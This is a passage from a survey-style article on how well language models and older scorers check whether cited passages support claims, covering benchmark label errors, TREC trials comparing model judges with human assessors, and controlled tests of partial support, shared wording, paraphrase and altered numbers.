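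Ding and colleagues prompted a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to rate support from 0 to 1, and it avoided the worst failures. It scored 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. It was well ahead of all eight scorers on ExpertQA but behind the best of them on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch. It cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 examples. Counting those as 0.5 lowers its results by 0.02 to 0.03. The prompt also cut off evidence after 1,500 characters, less than the average LFQA passage, so Claude might have done better with the full text.

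### Labels from two language models

Ding and colleagues recommend that users test candidate checkers on a labelled sample of their own data. Human labels are expensive, so they asked whether strong language models could supply them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 independently labelled 160 examples, 40 from each of the four datasets. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

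On evenly balanced data, these kappas correspond to agreement of about 92% between the models and 73% with people. The two models therefore gave the same verdict, opposite to the human label, on roughly 22% of the examples, or about 35 of the 160. If their errors had been unrelated, the models would have agreed with each other only about 61% of the time, so something must have led both to differ from the labels on the same examples.

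Two models that agree could be making the same error. Companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so two models may miss the same detail or read a vague sentence the same way. Their agreement would then be no evidence that they are right.

The human labels may also be wrong, or the annotators may have judged something slightly different. Li and colleagues attributed 26.8% of the GPT-3.5 errors they examined on AttributionBench to annotators having seen the whole web page while the model had only an extract.

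Claude and GPT-5.4 matched 93% and 88% of the human labels on AttributedQA, where five trained raters voted on each short answer, but only 58% and 63% on ExpertQA. The labelling may explain the gap, because on ExpertQA one specialist judged each answer and could assume common-sense facts. But ExpertQA's claims are also more technical, so the models may have got more of them wrong. On Stanford-GenSearch, the models agreed with each other even more closely than usual (kappa 0.90) but still differed from people. Ding and colleagues conclude that model labels are useful as supporting evidence only for short factual answers. Someone has to judge the disputed examples again to determine whether the labelling or model errors explain the disagreement.

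### Rechecking the human labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did this for 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They had already discarded claims that were obviously impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims copied from the source.

Four language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model contradicted the human label in 40% of cases. Other model judges then checked whether the explanations were complete and logical, which left 344 claims with a serious argument against the label. The researchers examined these, two people to a claim, at about four minutes each.

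They decided that the label was wrong for 117 claims and the model was wrong for 68. The remaining 159 were ambiguous. In one of these, a news story refers to "United" and the claim to the "Red Devils", a nickname for the football club Manchester United. A reader who doesn't know the nickname may not accept the claim. Overall, 6.7% of the 1,749 claims had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and scored the checkers again. The table shows macro-F1, with each checker's rank among nine in brackets.

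| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) |

All the scores rose by 8 to 13 points, and three larger models now scored higher than MiniCheck. Some of this change comes from how Seo and colleagues searched for errors. They could find a wrong label only if a large language model had disagreed with it, so every correction favoured such a model's verdict. The effect is clearest on the ambiguous claims, where o1 scored 9.4 and guessing would score about 50, because claims entered this group only after a similar model had disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used in the search from the comparison, but o1 probably resembles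 them more than MiniCheck does. Any wrong label that all four models agreed with remains uncorrected.

Most of the doubtful labels marked claims as unsupported. After the corrections and removals, supported claims rose from 872 to 897, while unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693. Among the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, the largest falls were in AggreFact-CNN, from 47 to 21, and ExpertQA, from 50 to 29. The leaderboard's top systems also score lowest on these two datasets. Low scores lead to more disputes and therefore more corrections, but since people confirmed each correction, bad labels must account for part of the apparent difficulty.

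Results on the corrected data support this. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the remaining LLM-AggreFact claims and added claims from HoVer, a dataset of claims that combine several facts. GPT-5.2 reached a macro-F1 of 82.6 on ExpertQA, where every leader on the original labels has a balanced accuracy of about 60. The measures differ, and only 86 ExpertQA claims were left, but neither fact alone can explain so large a gap. Across all 12 datasets, GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 and FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter checker that Si and colleagues trained, averaged 86.4, a difference well within chance. MiniCheck averaged 80.7, still ahead of GPT-4o at 76.1, even though GPT-4o had helped to find the errors.

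In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recheck the labels in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people judged 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, they agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. With the new labels, accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini and from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini. The estimated gains on SummEval were 2 to 4 points.

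In Atasoy and colleagues' study, the new judges mostly found errors that the original annotators had missed, which raised the share of unsupported summaries. Seo and colleagues mostly removed "unsupported" labels, so human labels evidently err in both directions. Atasoy and colleagues' figures are probably too favourable to the models, because the judges read the models' explanations before deciding. If the two judges still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and the models had two of the five votes.

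The evidence so far suggests that faulty or debatable labels cause much of the disagreement between strong models and people on these benchmarks. It does not show that the models are right whenever they agree with each other. Even among the 344 claims with the best arguments against the label, the model was wrong about one in five.

### What a benchmark score can show

If 6.7% of labels are wrong and a perfect checker matches the original label in half of the 9.1% of cases that are ambiguous, it will agree with the labels about 89% of the time. Near that level, a higher score may not mean a better checker.

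Two checkers with similar benchmark scores can make different kinds of errors. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, ran Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Average balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%. But Jev rejected fewer of the supported claims, about 18% compared with 27% for GPT-6 Astra, based on the published counts. An editor who must not miss a bad citation would therefore choose GPT-6 Astra, while one with little time for false alarms would choose Jev. Jev also cost about five cents per thousand claims, compared with nearly nine dollars for GPT-6 Astra.

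Jev's 73.3% is also more than five points below its 78.7% on the leaderboard. Do Rosario and Atef used their own prompt and a small sample from the benchmark's development data, and either could explain the difference. They add that both models may have seen the benchmark during training, since it has been public for years. A score from someone else's test therefore doesn't reliably predict the catch rate and false alarm rate on new material, because both depend on the prompt, the cut-off and the kinds of errors in the text.

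The alternative is the labelled sample that Ding and colleagues recommend. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a failure like the MNLI model's on LFQA, but not to choose between two checkers a few points apart. But if only 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 2,000 citations to find 100 unsupported ones.

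## Trials that set human assessors beside a model judge

In a side-by-side trial, people and a model grade the same new answers on the same scale. Benchmark labels, by contrast, come from people who judged older systems, often under different instructions from those given to the model judge. A large side-by-side trial took place in 2024 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation in which research teams run their systems on shared tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trains the human assessors.

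### The TREC 2024 trial

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST assessors on answers from 45 submitted systems to 36 topics. The topics were open-ended searches from Bing's logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems wrote their answers from a collection of about 113 million web passages and could cite up to 20 of them per sentence. Judging every citation would have cost too much, so the assessors and GPT-4o read only the first passage cited for each sentence and graded its support as full, partial or none. In GPT-4o's prompt, the researchers suggested the "according to" test and asked for a grade without an explanation.

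The assessors made 6,742 judgments from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14, they made 4,165 judgments after seeing GPT-4o's grade for each pair. Their grades matched GPT-4o's for 56% of the pairs judged from scratch and 72% of those where they had seen its grade. The table shows how the from-scratch judgments were distributed.

| Assessor's grade | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: full support |
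|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

These figures give a kappa of about 0.33. The middle grade causes much of the disagreement, since merging it with either of the other grades raises agreement to about 74%. Pairs of crowd workers in the 2023 search-engine audit agreed on 82% of their binary verdicts, though on different material. The TREC trial has no figure for how often two NIST assessors would agree, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement a better model could remove.

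GPT-4o gave the higher grade in 70% of its disagreements with the assessors. If the assessors' grades are treated as correct, flagging every sentence that GPT-4o graded below full support would catch 73% of the sentences that the assessors graded below full support and wrongly flag 25% of the others. Flagging only the sentences that it graded as having no support would catch 39% of those that the assessors graded that way and wrongly flag 7% of the others.

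The rise from 56% to 72% is harder to interpret because the two conditions covered different topics. Nearly all of it came from a drop in one-grade disagreements, from 37% of pairs to 20%, while opposite grades (full support against none) stayed at about 7.5%. Assessors who saw GPT-4o's grade apparently went along with it in borderline cases and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong. Seeing the grade may have helped them notice evidence they would have missed, or may simply have swayed them, and either would raise agreement.

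A related study of the same track gives some reason for caution. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) examined judgments of whether passages were relevant to a topic and found no sign that help from a model increased the correlation with fully manual judgments.

### Ranking systems and grading sentences

Thakur and colleagues also scored whole systems. They gave each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the average over all citations, while weighted recall is the average over all sentences, with 0 for a sentence that has no citation.

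They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A shorter version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), gives a tau of 0.884 for weighted precision judged from scratch, which means GPT-4o and the assessors put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Tau dropped to 0.47 when each data point was one system's score on one topic.

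As with AutoAIS, high agreement on whole systems is compatible with low agreement on single sentences. GPT-4o's grades averaged 0.64 points and the assessors' averaged 0.53, but adding 0.11 to every system's score would not change the ranking.

When assessors saw GPT-4o's grades, more individual grades matched, but tau for weighted precision was lower, at 0.792. The lower tau may be entirely due to noise, because averages over 14 topics are noisier than averages over 22.

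### Re-judging the disagreements

To find out which side was right, Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person grade them from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor:

| Original condition | Same grade as GPT-4o | Same grade as assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
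| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o's grade shown | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

In the remaining cases, the new judge chose the one grade that neither had given. Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people for assessing support.

The percentages overstate the case for GPT-4o. Someone who marked every pair "partial support" without reading anything would have matched GPT-4o on about 55% of the from-scratch disagreements and the assessors on about 29%, because GPT-4o used that grade more often. The kappas are better evidence because they correct for how often each grade was used, and they still suggest that the new judge read the passages more as GPT-4o did than as the assessors did.

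The result also covers only the disputed pairs, which were 44% of those judged from scratch, so a 20-point lead on them amounts to about 9 points over the whole set. Because the sample contained no pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, the trial could not reveal mistakes they shared.

The verdict's biggest weakness is that it depends on one person's standards. The re-judge rated half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had rated 47% of them as unsupported. GPT-4o was usually more generous than the assessors, so a generous re-judge would tend to agree with it. Re-judges can also be strict. In the study of news summaries by Atasoy and colleagues, they called the summary unsupported in 83% of the disputed cases from one dataset and 73% from the other. The two re-judges in that study agreed with each other on 88% and 83% of the cases, so a second re-judge at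 TREC might have narrowed or widened GPT-4o's lead.

Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, grade the disputed pairs with GPT-4o's prompt. On the from-scratch pairs, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o, compared with −0.20 with the assessors. This agreement adds little support for GPT-4o's grades, since both models graded about half of the pairs as partial support and may share a bias towards the middle grade.

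The developers of SAFE, a 2024 program that checks facts by searching the web, re-judged cases in which their program and human annotators disagreed. More recent studies have improved the design. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical text, also included disagreements among people. Of the 834 sections sent for a second look, 402 were ones where the original annotators had disagreed with each other, and another 389 were ones where an annotator had disagreed with GPT-5.

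*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a separate paper on the decision model Jev, added the missing control. From a set of 990 items, people who couldn't see the benchmark labels re-judged every item that Jev or GPT-6 Astra had got wrong according to those labels, plus a sample that both had got right. On JudgeBench, one of three benchmarks in the set, they supported GPT-6 Astra in 57 of its 69 disagreements with Jev, and Jev in one. JudgeBench tests the ability to pick the better of two answers, so the result doesn't carry over to citation checking, but the same procedure would work there.

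### Mistakes by GPT-4o and the assessors

Thakur and colleagues read some of the disputed pairs to see what had gone wrong. GPT-4o sometimes treated related terms as equivalent, such as police and security specialists. It also missed details at the end of a sentence and rated the support as full when the passage backed only the beginning. In other cases it rated the support as partial when the passage shared the sentence's theme but backed none of its content. This last error would help explain why GPT-4o so often chose "partial" where the assessors chose "none".

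The assessors' mistakes looked more like lapses of attention. One assessor marked "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. Assessors also missed statements in the middle or at the end of other passages. Occasionally they marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, as with one about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after another breakup. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic.

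Some of the listed errors are debatable. One answer said that Taylor Swift's relationship at 20 with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner was controversial because of the age difference. The cited article remarks that the relationship may have been illegal in many states. Thakur and colleagues consider this full support and count GPT-4o's "partial" rating as a mistake, but a strict reader could object that the article expresses its writer's disapproval and doesn't report a controversy.

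Judging only the first citation probably produced more of these borderline cases. If a sentence makes two points and cites a passage for each, the first passage should be rated as partial support, even though the sentence is properly sourced. A system that puts its best source first will also score higher than one that cites the same sources in a different order. The trial measures how well GPT-4o judges one short passage, which is easier than deciding whether several citations together support a sentence.

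### The TREC trials of 2025

The 2025 track kept the three grades and the rule about first citations, but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. NIST assessors graded 55 systems on 17 topics. GPT-OSS and the assessors again ranked the systems similarly, and the model was again more lenient, giving almost every system a higher weighted precision than the assessors did, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.44.

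The difference between the assessors' scores and GPT-OSS's varied a lot between systems. The assessors scored two systems nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.51, but GPT-OSS scored the first at 0.80 and the second at 0.57. A developer who had only the model's scores would have concluded that the first system was clearly better.

RAGTIME, another TREC track that year, had systems write reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), the automatic scorer, Auto-ARGUE, agreed less well with people than GPT-4o had in 2024. Kendall's tau for sentence support was 0.663, so Auto-ARGUE and the human assessors ranked about one pair of systems in six in opposite orders. Auto-ARGUE was also far more lenient than the assessors. It gave one system 0.96 for sentence support, while the human-based score was 0.56.

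However, the human-based scores are themselves uncertain because the assessors didn't finish judging the citations. The organisers used a language model to judge the rest, and it found most of them unsupported. Counting all the unjudged citations as unsupported would have barely changed the ranking of systems (tau of 0.91), but counting them as supported would have changed it a lot (0.48).

The overview concludes that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. This conclusion fits Auto-ARGUE's scores, which exceed 0.9 for many systems, but not the human-based scores, where the best system reached only 0.64. Strict treatment of the unjudged citations may have lowered the human-based scores.

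### Researchers checking research reports

TREC's assessors were trained generalists. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with people who knew the field. It studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade long reports on computer science questions.

In Hwang and colleagues' first experiment, experts chose which claims to check, so the experts and Gemini often judged different ones. The team then set the claims in advance and asked 15 researchers in language processing and AI to assess 80 of them against excerpts from the cited sources. These researchers agreed with Gemini 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported its claim.

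When Gemini and a researcher disagreed about full support, 85% of the time Gemini had passed a claim that the researcher rejected. If the researchers were right, Gemini wrongly passed about 21 of the 80 claims and wrongly flagged about 4. With so few claims, the 69% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Excluding Elicit's claims raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. Hwang and colleagues infer that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. The AIS procedure would have screened out such claims at its first stage, before anyone looked at the source. But a deployed checker has to judge unclear claims too, and a verdict of "fully supported" on a claim that experts can't interpret is itself a failure. The lower figures, which include Elicit's claims, therefore better indicate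 how the judge would perform on unfiltered reports.

In the first experiment, Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deeper expertise changed the results. Gemini and experts each judged which of two reports had citations that more fully supported its claims. They agreed on 63% of pairs when the question was near the expert's field, and on 53% when experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people with deeper knowledge expect more from the evidence. The difference could also be due to chance, because the two groups had only 60 and 75 pairs.

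Newer judges can be stricter than people. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several models with two annotators, who had agreed on 87.8% of 49 shared claims. Gemini 3 Flash matched one annotator on 90.2% of claims and the other on 95.0%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the instructions about overstated claims more strictly.

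Those percentages don't give Gemini's catch rate, because the researchers chose as many claims that it had passed as claims that it had flagged. If it passes most claims in normal use, even a small share of wrong passes could mean many missed errors.

### DEER and the shortage of bad citations

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for expert-level research reports. Its checker also covers sentences without a citation of their own, by tracing them to sources cited earlier in the report. Two people with relevant expertise independently judged a random sample of 100 claims against their sources, with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences by discussion. The drawback of sampling at random was that the sample contained few unsupported claims, with 82 judged supported and only 5 unsupported. The other 13 presumably had sources that could not be opened, for which the instructions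 provided a separate label.

The checker, which runs on GPT-5-mini, was 77.0% accurate on this set. Of the 87 claims with a clear verdict, 82 were supported, so a program that passed every claim would have scored 94% on them. The checker's accuracy implies about 20 errors on those 87 claims. At most 5 of these errors can be unsupported claims that it passed, so it must have rejected at least 15 of the 82 supported claims, a false alarm rate of at least 18%.

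Some of these false alarms probably occur because the checker reads only the two most relevant chunks of each source, about 1,000 tokens each, to keep the cost to about 95 cents per thousand claims. Reading four chunks raised accuracy to 79.3% and the cost to $1.28. In a separate comparison, giving the model the full source instead of selected chunks raised its F1 from 87 to 92 but more than tripled the cost.

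Five unsupported claims were too few to estimate how often the checker catches them, so Han and colleagues created more by negating supported claims or changing their numbers. Human reviewers confirmed that the altered claims were false or unsupported. The checker was 88.5% accurate on this second set. But a reversed meaning or a wrong number is a definite error, while many of the disputes at TREC were over how much of a sentence a passage had to cover.

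## Controlled tests of what checkers misread

Han and colleagues' altered claims are a small example of a controlled test, in which the experimenter changes one feature of a claim or passage, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the checker's verdict changes when it should. The experimenter knows what changed and usually knows the right verdict, unlike with an ordinary citation.

### Partial support accepted as full

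Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, tested whether nine automatic scorers could tell full, partial and no support apart. They did not alter any text. They used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from the 2023 search-engine audit, which annotators had already sorted into those three groups, and compared two groups at a time. Here is one partly supported statement, with the passage condensed:

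- Passage: The most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island.
- Claim: The most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania.

The table shows the AUROC of four of the scorers.

| Scorer | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| AlignScore | 0.908 | 0.814 | 0.698 |
| BERTScore | 0.916 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
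| GPT-3.5, three grades | 0.578 | 0.528 | 0.555 |

AutoAIS distinguishes fully supported claims from unsupported ones well, but it scores a random partly supported claim above a random fully supported one about 18% of the time.

The way these scorers work probably explains the pattern. An entailment model learns to reject any hypothesis that doesn't follow completely, so it gives many partly supported claims the same very low scores as irrelevant ones. AutoAIS gave one partly supported claim a score of 0.0004. BERTScore matches the texts word by word, so its score rises with the share of the claim that the passage covers. That helps it distinguish partial support from none, but a claim with one unsupported detail can score almost as high as a fully supported one.

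GPT-3.5 performed close to chance. It had done better on claims from the same audit, with a macro-F1 of 66%, when Li and colleagues asked it for a simple yes or no, so the prompt may partly explain the poor result.

### Shared words taken for support

A cited passage usually shares many words with the claim whether or not it supports it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether entailment models mistake shared words for support. Their test set, HANS, contains pairs such as this one:

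- Passage: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Claim: The actor paid the judge.

In some pairs, every word of the claim is in the passage, but the roles are reversed. Other pairs test narrower shortcuts. A model might accept any unbroken run of words from the passage, and so treat "The doctor near the actor danced" as support for "The actor danced." Or it might accept any complete clause, and treat "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as support for "The artist slept." McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates, and relying on shared words gives the right answer for half of them.

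Four models trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, were nearly always right when shared words pointed to the right answer. When shared words were misleading, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, missed every pair that swapped subject and object.

This shortcut usually works on the training data. Among the MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, the premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 and doesn't in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn to make an exception for negation and otherwise keep the shortcut. BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tasks, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the data. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the errors.

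Similar wording can mislead a checker even without a trick sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe a claim that listed treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome, including wrist splints. The cited passage was on the same subject but didn't mention those treatments, yet AutoAIS gave the claim a middling score. To prevent a related mistake, the judge prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a rule that a passage is irrelevant if it is about a different thing with the same name, such as a planet instead of a chemical element.

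### Sound paraphrase rejected

A checker that depends on matching words can also reject a claim that restates its source correctly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, with the passage condensed, annotators found full support but AutoAIS gave a score of 0.055:

- Passage: If children may train as professional athletes, they should be allowed to take the same drugs.
- Claim: Others believe that performance-enhancing drugs should be allowed in sports.

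Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model failed because the passage doesn't specify which drugs it refers to. A strict reader might consider the model's answer correct, since the passage's argument about children is conditional.

In *Where did you get that?*, Conroy and colleagues (2025) found a more general bias in experiments from 2023. SummaC consistently scored summaries made of copied sentences above summaries that GPT-3.5 had written or reworded. A copied sentence exactly matches one in the source, while a rewritten sentence often merges facts from several and so scores low even if it is accurate.

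Numbers allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can restate a figure without changing its meaning. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims about quantities, each with evidence gathered by fact-checkers, and asked models whether the claims were true. They then replaced exact figures with correct approximations ("about 1000 dollars" for 1,025 dollars), correct ranges ("between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent), or wrong figures. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on claims that were true before editing.

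| Version of the claim | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Correct approximation | True | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| Correct range | True | 55% | 73% | 82% |
| Wrong number, in words | False | 73% | 86% | 86% |
| Wrong approximation | False | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Wrong range | False | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Random number | False | 91% | 89% | 90% |
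| Minus sign added | False | 47% | 33% | 39% |
| Digits replaced by # signs | False | 19% | 20% | 17% |

GPT-4o often rejected correct ranges, but the two newer models accepted them about as often as the original figures. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. When ranges replaced the original figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of true claims fell by 39 points if it answered directly and by 10 points if it reasoned first.

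All three models in the table rejected at least a fifth of the unaltered true claims. Some of these rejections may be justified. The labels record whether fact-checkers found the claim true, but Aarnes and Setty removed the fact-checkers' summaries from the evidence, so the remaining evidence may not always have established the claim.

### Wrong numbers accepted

GPT-5.4 Pro caught only 74% of the false versions overall, but the two strangest edits, the # signs and the minus sign, account for most of its misses. It caught about 90% of the other four. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two other models and found that the models treated the # signs as a blank to fill in from the evidence, and the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen. A human reader might well do the same. An AI system is also unlikely to write a claim with its digits blanked out, so we can learn little about ordinary citations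 from these low scores.

Small errors in ordinary figures are a more realistic problem. To make the wrong numbers in words, Aarnes and Setty raised the original figure by 10% in the 2025 study, and GPT-5 missed about 14% of them. It missed only about 6% of the wrong approximations, which were off by 40% or more before rounding. One model's reasoning shows how a wrong figure can pass:

- Passage: The amount was $300,000.
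- Claim: The amount was $330,000.

The model labeled this a minor discrepancy and accepted the claim. When the prompt included an example of each kind of false edit, the model labeled the same discrepancy a significant mismatch. These examples made models stricter in general. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, the examples raised the share of added minus signs it caught from 59% to 88%, but lowered the share of unaltered true claims it accepted from 72% to 63%.

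### Passages that differ in one fact

An experimenter can also keep the claim fixed and change the passage. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia's revision history, which is full of nearly identical sentences that report different facts. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences, found that 107,056 of them changed a fact, and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. In this example, an editor had updated the sales of a Toyota car:

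- Passage: The Prius family has sold 4.7 million units (5.264 million in the revised version).
- Claim: Prius sold less than 5 million units.

Schuster and colleagues told annotators to avoid copying exact values where possible, so the claim's figure appears in neither version and a checker has to compare the numbers. When they could, annotators also wrote a second claim that only the revised version supports. This prevents a checker from succeeding by learning which kinds of claims tend to be true.

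Real revisions mostly concern facts that change often, such as sales and case counts. To cover other facts, annotators also invented revisions, for example by rewriting a passage to support a false claim. A checker that answers from memory will get these invented cases wrong. The dataset has about 326,000 claim-passage pairs from real revisions and 163,000 from invented ones.

A model trained on FEVER, the older set of Wikipedia claims, changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the passage changed. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. General models now do about as well without such training. In 2026, Aarnes and Setty gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 5,227 pairs of passages that differed only in a number. It gave the right verdict on both passages in 84% of pairs. A checker that ignored the passage would score zero, since it would give the same verdict twice. Qwen3-8B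 may have seen some of VitaminC in training, because the dataset has been public since 2021.

A related problem arises when two texts describe the same subject at different times. In *Where did you get that?*, software matched sentences in machine-written news summaries to similar sentences in the source articles. Of the 12 contradictions that B and colleagues classified, 5 arose because the matched sentence described a different period, when the facts were different.

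### Eight model judges on one altered report

Leung and colleagues tried many kinds of error on newer judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They took a long cited report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its claims using 19 kinds of edit. The result contains 624 pairs of claims and citations. One altered claim cites a calculus textbook:

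- Passage: A Taylor series is an infinite sum of terms.
- Claim: A Taylor series is a finite sum of terms.

Six language models drafted the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all, confirming the unanimous verdicts and settling the split ones. When the models split on factual support, each matched the reviewer only 43% to 67% of the time, so the reviewer did not just follow one of them. But seeing all six agree may have discouraged the reviewer from correcting unanimous mistakes. Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested.

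The judges' F1 scores for identifying supported citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, which scored lowest. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the second cheapest, scored 0.72, ahead of several more expensive models. The judges may still differ in accuracy despite the overlapping intervals. They all judged the same pairs, so a direct comparison could detect smaller differences.

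Judges with similar F1 scores differed greatly in leniency. The published F1 scores and false alarm rates imply these catch rates:

| Judge | F1 | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 86% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 98% | 47% |

In a set of 1,000 citations with 50 bad ones, GPT-5.4-mini would catch about 43 and wrongly flag about 170 good ones. GPT-OSS-120B would catch 49 but wrongly flag about 450. These differences also matter to developers who use a judge's verdicts as training rewards, the use Leung and colleagues had in mind.

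They conclude that the judges' main weakness is rejecting supported claims. In the TREC trials and in Hwang and colleagues' study, by contrast, model judges were more lenient than people. The labels may explain part of the difference. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, but only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported, so either the original report already had many bad citations or the labels are very strict.

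### Negation, hedges and causes

Leung and colleagues also measured how often the judges rejected each kind of altered claim. The judges rejected close to 100% of negations. The rate was lowest, at about 86%, for claims that credited something to the wrong person or organisation, understated a number or effect, or mixed true and false statements. The judges also rejected at least 86% of claims that swapped cause and effect, a change similar to swapping subject and object, which BERT missed every time.

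These rates suggest that reversed meanings are now a much smaller problem than they were for older entailment models, but that model judges still wrongly accept partly supported claims and changes of degree more often than reversals. The rates probably overstate how well the judges notice the edits, because some altered claims must already have had bad citations, and a strict judge rejects many claims whatever their wording. Comparing the verdict on each altered claim with the verdict on its original would separate these effects, as VitaminC's pairs do.

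Hedges are an example of a change of degree. B and colleagues found one in a GPT-3.5 summary of a report on a cyberattack, which amounted to this:

- Passage: The attackers likely compromised the network.
- Claim: The attackers highly likely compromised the network.

Both general analysts and cybersecurity experts marked this as a contradiction, although the claim adds only one word. Some of Leung and colleagues' edits exaggerate or understate numbers or effects, but none specifically alters a hedge.

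Nor do any of their 19 edits turn a correlation into a cause, as in this example:

- Passage: Patients who took the drug had fewer strokes.
- Claim: The drug prevented strokes.

The claim matches the source's wording and direction of effect, and it may even be true. To reject it, a checker has to account for the possibility that healthier patients may have been more likely to take the drug. A high catch rate for swapped causes therefore doesn't show that a checker would detect this error.

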